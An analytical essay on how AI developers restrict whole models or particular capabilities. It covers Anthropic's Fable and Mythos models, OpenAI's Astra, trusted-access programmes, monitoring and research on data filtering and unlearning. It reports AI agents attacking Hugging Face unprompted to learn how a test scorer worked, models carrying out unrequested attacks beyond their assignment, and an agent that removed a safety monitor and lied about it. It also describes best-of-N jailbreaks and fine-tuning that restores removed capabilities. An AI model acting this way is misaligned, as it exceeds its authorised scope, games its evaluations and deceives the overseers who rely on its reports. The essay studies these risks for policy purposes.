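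The clearest example of this last problem is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked.

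Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the incident one of his two main reasons for slowing down AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the damage was minimal and no one was hurt, but he worries that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a worry about the future rather than a measurement, and Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI. But he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

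The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for this kind of behaviour in OpenAI's Astra before its release, running the model in a simulated network with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations rely on.

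That is more than a fourfold difference, but the figures count only completed attacks, so Sol may have made fewer attempts, or made as many and failed more often. A developer deciding what to fix would need to know which, but it hardly matters to an argument about general ability, since a model that oversteps its instructions becomes more dangerous as its skills improve. Because the classifiers were off, the test also can't show how often the public version of Astra would complete such attacks. A classifier that recognises attack code might block it whether a user asked for the attack or the model began it unprompted.

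OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a developer may respond to an alignment problem that isn't confined to one field of misuse. The company had planned a public release for October 2026. In September it shelved the model because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model that oversteps its scope might do so while reorganising a customer database or booking a flight, and blocking questions about hacking or viruses wouldn't prevent that.

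So the shelving is a good example of a whole-model restriction that fits the evidence for it. It is less clear how bad the evidence must be to justify such a restriction. In October, as The Vanguard USA notes, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. That model was already on general release, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The tests behind the shelving were OpenAI's own, so outsiders have little basis for comparing the three models.

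A developer could release an unreliable agent with limited access instead of withholding it or releasing it in full. OpenAI could in principle have offered GPT-6.1 Astra as a chatbot without access to files, accounts or the internet, so that most harm from overstepping would have needed a person to carry it out. This would have restricted the model's access on every subject and left its answers available to everyone, but it would also have removed most of what makes an agent worth buying.

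Theft and internal use call for other measures, such as security and monitoring, which ordinary customers don't notice. A ban on outside release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model involved was unreleased.

Anthropic has since applied the widest restriction of all by delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wants the time to strengthen the protection of the model's weights and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Both reasons for the delay concern harm that doesn't depend on a customer's request.

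The reach of this argument depends on how much one trusts monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason for distrust, which is that a model working against its developers could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's safety standards fall far short, but still grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. That concession doesn't extend to much more capable models.

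### A limit that is easier to apply and check

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-known example of restricting a whole model, and simplicity was a major reason for it. The company wanted the organisations in Project Glasswing to use the model for defence and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Most of the evidence for the model's hacking skill came from Anthropic itself.

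Anthropic restricted every use of Mythos Preview, although the finding concerned hacking. A hospital outside the project couldn't use the model even to summarise medical records, although nobody thought summaries were dangerous. Anthropic did not yet have a filter it trusted to tell hacking from harmless uses, and an access list let it act without one. It had to decide only once whether to trust each organisation, whereas a classifier has to judge every request.

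Outsiders can also sometimes check a wide limit more easily than a narrow one. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but testing whether a classifier blocks dangerous requests takes long, skilled attacks. The result may no longer hold once the developer updates the classifier. This difference matters most for agreements between competitors, who have reason to distrust each other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as wanting a first limit based on "some key metric we can track across labs".

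Perplexity isn't that metric yet. Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. According to thezvi, this is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, but only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case. He suggested that laboratories might have to report bits per byte, which measures prediction per unit of text and so doesn't depend on how a developer defines a token. A developer could also train on shared test data and improve its score without improving its model.

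The proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters finding relayed in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

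Limits on training and internal use are harder to check than limits on sales, because nobody outside the company can see how it trains or uses its models internally. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, but thezvi reports that they have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Giving a regulator the power to block models creates another problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who would hold that power.

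Closing a model is simple because the developer does not have to decide which requests are dangerous. Guarding the weights and logging every session do not require that decision either, which weakens simplicity as an argument for closing the model. Developers often discover misuse from logs only after it has happened, so logging suits harms that they can still contain at that point.

### Loosening the limit later

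Anthropic was able to loosen its limit two months later, with Fable 5, once it had classifiers it was willing to rely on. If it had released Mythos Preview first and then found the safeguards inadequate, it could have withdrawn the model but not the exploits users had already written with it. A developer that publishes weights can't withdraw the model either.

The difference between waiting and releasing is smaller for a model that stays on the developer's servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues this for biology and hacking, on the grounds that the developer can withdraw a model that people clearly misuse and that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything larger. But the post adds that a good record with earlier models is little comfort where even one successful team would be too many. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for biological weapons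 than for most hacking, where defenders can often repair a flaw after the first attacks.

Waiting is also useful only if the developer uses the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints he has in mind. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

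Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into a proposal for legislation. He rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles. According to the summary in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the fifth would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The block would apply to the whole model, but the developer could lift it by improving the safeguards, and nothing in the summary rules out narrow safeguards.

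Another of the principles is narrower from the start because it restricts only one use of a model. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The model's general strength triggers the wait, but staff could use the model for other work in the meantime.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A permanent ban lacks the advantage of being reversible, so their case depends on the stronger claim that no future safeguard would make such a system controllable. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explicitly rejects that claim when he writes that he believes people can build AI safely.

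## The case for restricting particular capabilities

In June 2026 the US government restricted two whole models because of a concern about hacking, and the people who protested were in effect arguing publicly for narrower limits. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. It had also given approved organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the block on cybersecurity. Within days the Trump administration ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

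*The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* traces the order to reported findings that unauthorised people had reached the restricted models and that users could sometimes get round the safeguards on the public ones. Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that some restrictions are necessary but wants the government and developers to set them together, openly and consistently. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a harsher reading from Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, who thinks the administration used export controls as a legal tool when its real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored both models.

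### The arguments against closing the whole model

More than a hundred security leaders signed an open letter against the order. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak that prompted the order had only let people use Fable 5 for secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as saying that nobody could give Fable 5, the public model, the whole Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) and ask for all its security bugs. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

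The argument for restricting particular capabilities is that a restriction should match the danger that tests find. If tests show that a model has one dangerous ability, and then that users can get around the safeguard blocking it, the evidence supports repairing the safeguard. It gives no reason to withdraw the model from people who use it for unrelated work, such as accounting.

The low share of blocked sessions at launch suggests that most customers are in the accountant's position. Anthropic advertised, for example, that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe, which would have taken a team more than two months. Stripe reported this and Anthropic published it, so the figure may overstate the model's ability, but nobody had suggested that this kind of work was dangerous.

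Another argument is that defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Somebody has to find a flaw before it can be repaired, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of the Firefox browser, and that Cloudflare ran the model on live code in critical parts of its infrastructure, where the model could combine several minor bugs and write test code to check whether they were exploitable.

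Several people add that time is short. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. In May, the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) published a letter asking the US National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. Ferren cites estimates that the leading Chinese models are three to eight months behind the American ones. He wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some malicious actors get them too. He compares this to open-source software and bug bounties, which strengthen systems even though they also expose weaknesses.

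The argument from defence supports capability-specific restrictions less strongly than their supporters suggest, because it works only if the developer makes exceptions for people who need the blocked ability. Mozilla and Cloudflare did their work while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, so a whole-model restriction with a list of approved users served them well. A block on cybersecurity, by contrast, affects security teams most. The letter's signatories knew this and recalled that Fable 5's strict guardrails had become a "source of humor" among security specialists on launch day. A bank's security team would rather be an approved user of a closed model than have open access to one that refuses to discuss its work.

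The letter's claim about marginal risk also applies to defenders. Its signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese open-source model Kimi 2.7 as alternatives. If those models are close substitutes, releasing Fable 5 helped attackers little, but withdrawing it also did defenders little harm. The letter's narrower claim, that other models could do what the jailbreak had unlocked, is easier to defend.

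The last argument is that a developer has little reason to improve its safeguards if it must restrict the whole model regardless. But Anthropic built the classifiers for Fable 5 while it was withholding Mythos Preview, having said in April that it hoped to give all users that level of ability once its safeguards were strong enough. A whole-model restriction can evidently motivate good engineering if the developer can get it lifted by improving its safeguards. The argument is stronger against permanent bans, or against orders that don't make clear what would satisfy the government.

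Once a model is on sale, a narrow restriction also creates commercial pressure to block less, because false positives annoy paying customers. Blocking less doesn't always make the restriction more accurate.

### One model under several permissions

When a member of the public sends a request to Fable 5, it goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers read the exchange. They look for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.
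2. If they flag nothing, Fable 5 answers, and its performance is effectively that of Mythos 5.
3. If they flag the request, they stop Fable 5 from responding, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead.
4. The user receives a notice that the weaker model is answering.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also has a setting that refuses flagged requests outright, and lists building cutting-edge AI as another flagged topic.

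Ferren recounts that Anthropic apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its responses to users suspected of trying to replicate its technology. A hidden limit is harder for copiers to work around, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell whether the limit caused a poor answer. Ferren warns that American allies won't adopt a model that its developer can secretly weaken.

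A restriction on particular capabilities can still be broad. Anthropic's cyber block covers writing exploits and related tasks, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. In biology, the company had previously blocked only a small selection of weapons-related questions. It widened the block for Fable 5 because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

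In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. They outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. To prevent that kind of misuse, Anthropic blocked the public from using the models for most work in two sciences.

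Project Glasswing lifts the cyber block for its partners, and the planned biology programme would lift only the block on biology and chemistry. The table below shows which model answers each group of users. It assumes that the other blocks work as they do for the public, because Anthropic described each programme as lifting one block.

| User | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Suspected distillation | Everything else |
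|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 for most requests | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 for most requests | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
| Selected biologists (planned in June) | Opus 4.8 | Full model | Opus 4.8 | Full model |

None of these groups gets the full model in every column. A criminal who entered the biology programme by deception would get no help with hacking, whereas a place on an access list for an unrestricted model would give him every capability. However, a legitimate user who works in both fields, such as someone securing a virology laboratory's computers, needs two approvals.

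Anthropic kept this design in later versions but changed some of the restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the September model lets the public look for software vulnerabilities but still sends requests to write exploits to an Opus model. Life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic runs with the US government. The program leaves all the other safeguards in place.

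In August Anthropic added a third way to use Claude Mythos 5, besides the public version and vetted access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background for a fixed task. The customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasons that direct access poses the greatest danger because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards harm.

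This should make careful vetting of each customer less important, but the outputs can still do harm, because a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic says its own scanning product is for code the customer owns, and much of the protection this offers depends on how well Anthropic can check ownership.

### A model rated Critical on general release

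OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra in September, although the model had the highest cybersecurity rating in the company's framework. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with access to follow for members of Daybreak Blue, its trusted access programme for defensive work. Anyone with ordinary access could use the model for other work. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers, and checked for signs of abuse after the fact.

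OpenAI also tightens the limits for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring uses more context. A user's permissions therefore depend on both what they have proved about themselves and OpenAI's assessment of their risk.

Daybreak Blue is a large exception to the public restriction. The exploit-writing scores that OpenAI published as part of its case for the Critical rating came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so members of the programme can use much of the ability that led to the rating. The risk from their access depends on how well OpenAI selects and monitors them, and the public restriction does little to reduce it.

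OpenAI treated the framework's halt on development at Critical as a condition it could meet, although a general release seems hard to reconcile with that halt. It argued that a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm either through a malicious user or through its own unauthorised actions. After the summer's pauses, it concluded that its strengthened protections sufficiently minimised both risks.

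In support of this, OpenAI said its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. If so, a model can be more dangerous in a laboratory that has switched off its safeguards for testing than in public use with them on, which is a point in favour of releasing models with safeguards.

A critic of the release can object that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that its own model had passed. A narrow restriction is also poorly suited to the second danger, which can arise in any task. OpenAI tested for this danger with honeypots, which are tempting targets set up to see whether a model will attack them. Without cyber safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

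That result contrasts with what the UK's AI Security Institute saw in its own simulation, where Astra completed attacks that nobody had requested. Both results can be correct, since the two tests involved different tasks, but together they suggest that good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

### What still covers the whole model

Capability-specific restrictions work only alongside other protections that apply to every user. The most obvious is securing the weights, since anyone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. The block on distillation guards against people copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking, which copiers had done to extract its reasoning.

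Monitoring is similarly broad. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra's reasoning and actions that can stop a task when it detects possible unauthorised activity. A person using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may then have to review the action before the work continues, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this can interrupt legitimate work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity, especially when an agent has been running for a long time.

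Data retention caused more trouble with customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person accessed it. Individual subscribers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but the rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing.

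Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In a "best-of-N" jailbreak, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks each prompt separately may let the successful one through, while a system that compares them can detect the attempt. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over several sessions and accounts.

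Anthropic calls a model "covered" when its abilities are a large enough step up to call for extra safeguards. *Covered Models* states the scope: "These policies follow the model." The surveillance therefore covered everybody, even though the restriction it supported was narrow. A law firm that never asks about computers or viruses had to accept stored records because other people might misuse the model for hacking.

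Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI was then testing it with early customers. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems scan them over a rolling period, and any warnings go to the customer's staff.

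The arrangement suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It gives much less protection if the customer itself is the attacker, because the attacker would then be the first to see the warning. Anthropic had introduced storage because checking each interaction separately was not enough, but it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. The real-time classifiers still apply to those customers, but for now Anthropic is less able to connect their requests.

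In July, Anthropic required everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to switch on data retention. By November, it allowed exceptions; Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the Mythos models require 30 days of retention by default, but that eligible members of the programme who already have zero retention can keep it. The users with the most dangerous permissions are arguably the last for whom a developer should relax record-keeping, although many of them also handle the most confidential material.

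### Turning permissions into fixed tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own permissions. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose a common scheme that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would administer. The lowest tier, for learning, offers modest models that anyone may download or use anonymously. The second, for research and development, requires more identification for more capable systems. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes and with full records.

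An assessor would place each system by looking at four things: how capable it is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and what its developer offers it for and has shown about its safety. The highest result decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

A modest model that works for days with authority over outside accounts could reach the third tier because of its autonomy alone. Its developer can't lower that tier by calling the product educational, since a declared purpose can only raise it.

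The scheme would make decisions about access more predictable and leave fewer of them to developers. But the maximum rule makes the scheme broad, because one alarming result moves the whole system to a higher tier. Fable 5 would probably belong in the third tier, which would close it to the public, even though Anthropic's classifiers are meant to make public access safe. An assessor could avoid this by treating Fable 5 with its classifiers as a separate system from Mythos 5. The proposal would fit the narrow approach much better if it made this distinction explicit.

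Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program assigns users one of three levels according to the kind of security work they do. When the levels took effect in October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. A user's level changes what they may do with the model in cybersecurity, but not in other domains.

### Whether vetting only moves the problem

The main objection to trusted access is that a developer that can't tell a defender's prompt from an attacker's must instead judge which users are defenders, which is also hard. It may misjudge a user, or somebody may steal a trusted user's account. Ferren's report that unauthorised people reached restricted models suggests the worry is realistic, and Anthropic says it has seen criminals misuse business customers' credentials.

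Vetting also gives the developer power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies now help decide who gets it. Nationality can also matter, since Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations at launch. A public body could take over the vetting, as Toh and Jain recommend, but after the June order a foreign hospital might not trust an American agency any more than an American company.

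Defenders of trusted access can answer that restricting a whole model also requires vetting, and of more people. If only approved users may use the model, the developer has to check accountants and translators as well as security researchers. If the restriction covers only a dangerous capability, the developer checks only the people who want that capability, and can look at each of them more closely. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, notes that Anthropic reviews applications to its cyber programme directly. Someone approved by mistake can also do less damage if the blocks on other capabilities stay on.

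This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a list of approved users, but not to someone who would give the ability to nobody. It also gets weaker as the programmes grow. Anthropic has already added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. Ferren and the signatories of the June letter want access extended much further, to ordinary programmers and small security teams, and no developer can examine all of them as carefully as it examined the first few.

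Expanding access to the unrestricted model is riskier in biology than in cybersecurity, because a dishonest biologist might need to use it only once. That is a reason to keep the biology programme small even as the cyber programme grows.

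## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from the rest of a model

Restricting a particular capability assumes that a developer can remove or block it without changing the rest of the model. People who favour whole-model restrictions doubt this, because they think dangerous abilities grow out of general ability. The answer may differ by domain, since exploit writing could be hard to separate from ordinary programming while knowledge of particular pathogens could be fairly self-contained.

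A developer can try to separate a dangerous capability from the rest of a model in two places. The first is inside the model, by producing weights that lack the capability and keep everything else. The second is at the point of use, where the model has the capability and a classifier has to recognise requests for it. Separation can be possible in one place and not in the other. For example, a pharmacist can't forget which doses are lethal without also forgetting which are safe, but can often recognise a customer who is asking for a lethal dose.

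### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train it on text that contains that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and built the filter in steps:

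1. Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two.
3. In the strict version of the filter, the program deleted all the other documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in.

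The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they also built harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of these, which required them to rate each answer separately, and they showed no net loss on subjects outside biology.

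Anthropic's own experiment had a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

After filtering, the model was not significantly worse at code, prose or general knowledge. But it had scored only slightly above chance on the dangerous capability before filtering, and it kept two-thirds of that margin. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the model's performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell first.

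Removing whole documents from training data is imprecise, since a harmless article may contain two sentences of virology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related subject, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss elsewhere.

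Filtering has also been the usual safeguard for protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that contained no viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the ability, for at most about $80 in computing time.

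### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Filtering works only if the developer finds nearly all the relevant text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that steers what a model learns about a subject into a chosen part of the network during training, then deletes that part. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the method used 20 virology-related tokens as its signal for what to steer. After the deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error (log-perplexity) was 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on general web text.

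Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined this into a method called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small set of weights in each layer for biology, and training on biology articles changed only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally, then set the reserved weights to zero.

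The method works well even with poorly labelled data. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish training text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. During training, once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish was stored there too.

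One training run also gives the developer two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. The developer could offer the complete model to vetted users and the reduced one to everyone else. Anthropic does much the same with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it uses a classifier to block the ability in the public version, whereas the reduced model would lack the ability itself. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as a 5% cut in computing power would. Shilov and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept because their models were orders of magnitude smaller than frontier ones.

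### Unlearning, and how quickly knowledge returns

Unlearning modifies a finished model, so it is far cheaper than training a new one. In a common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model further until text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activity inside the network, while activity on other text stays the same.

Fine-tuning easily reverses the effect. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology through RMU regained it after 50 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the model with deleted weights needed 350. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special biology content, quickly made it ineffective. Earlier research they cite suggests this happens because training a finished model usually makes only shallow changes and leaves its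 underlying abilities intact.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the unlearning into pretraining. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring its predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model. That is 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the model.

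| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Subject to remove | Effect on other subjects | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | No net loss outside biology | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Weapons knowledge | No significant drop | The study did not test this |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
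| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Slight general loss | 92 million tokens (13 million after RMU) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Some loss in biology, little elsewhere | 2.09 million tokens (0.10 million after filtering alone) |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Almost none | At most about $80 of computing |

The token counts are comparable only within a study. Filtering alone lasted for at least 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and for about 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's, although their model was four times as large. The studies removed different kinds of text and measured recovery on different material. A developer therefore can't assume that its own filter will last as long as one in these papers.

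None of the 2026 experiments in the table used a model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter models of 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, prone to error and slow to produce results, which is likely part of the reason. The limited evidence on model size favours separation, because filtering weakens the unwanted ability more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found this in protein models and cite a study by Roland and others that found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The evidence on how well filtering withstands fine-tuning is mixed. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo a filter fell as a share of the original training in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in the protein models.

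### When the weights are public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A restriction on a particular capability has much chance of lasting after publication only if the model itself lacks that capability, which is why so much of this research concerns open models.

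Removing a capability mostly makes it more expensive to restore, and so far restoring it is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran, with 305 million tokens, would cost less than $100 in computing. But O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* that good data could be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need more dangerous material. The argument seems right for knowledge that only specialists have, but less so for published virology, which an attacker can download.

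An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the supplied passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They note that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model might add little. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, they suggest using its ability to draw on supplied text to provide trusted access. The developer would filter the model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for vetted users.

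Developers have used filtering in released models, though they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

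In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers tried to separate hacking capabilities from the rest of their models. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases followed the government's draft export rules. Alibaba went further by withholding the weights of its latest Qwen model.

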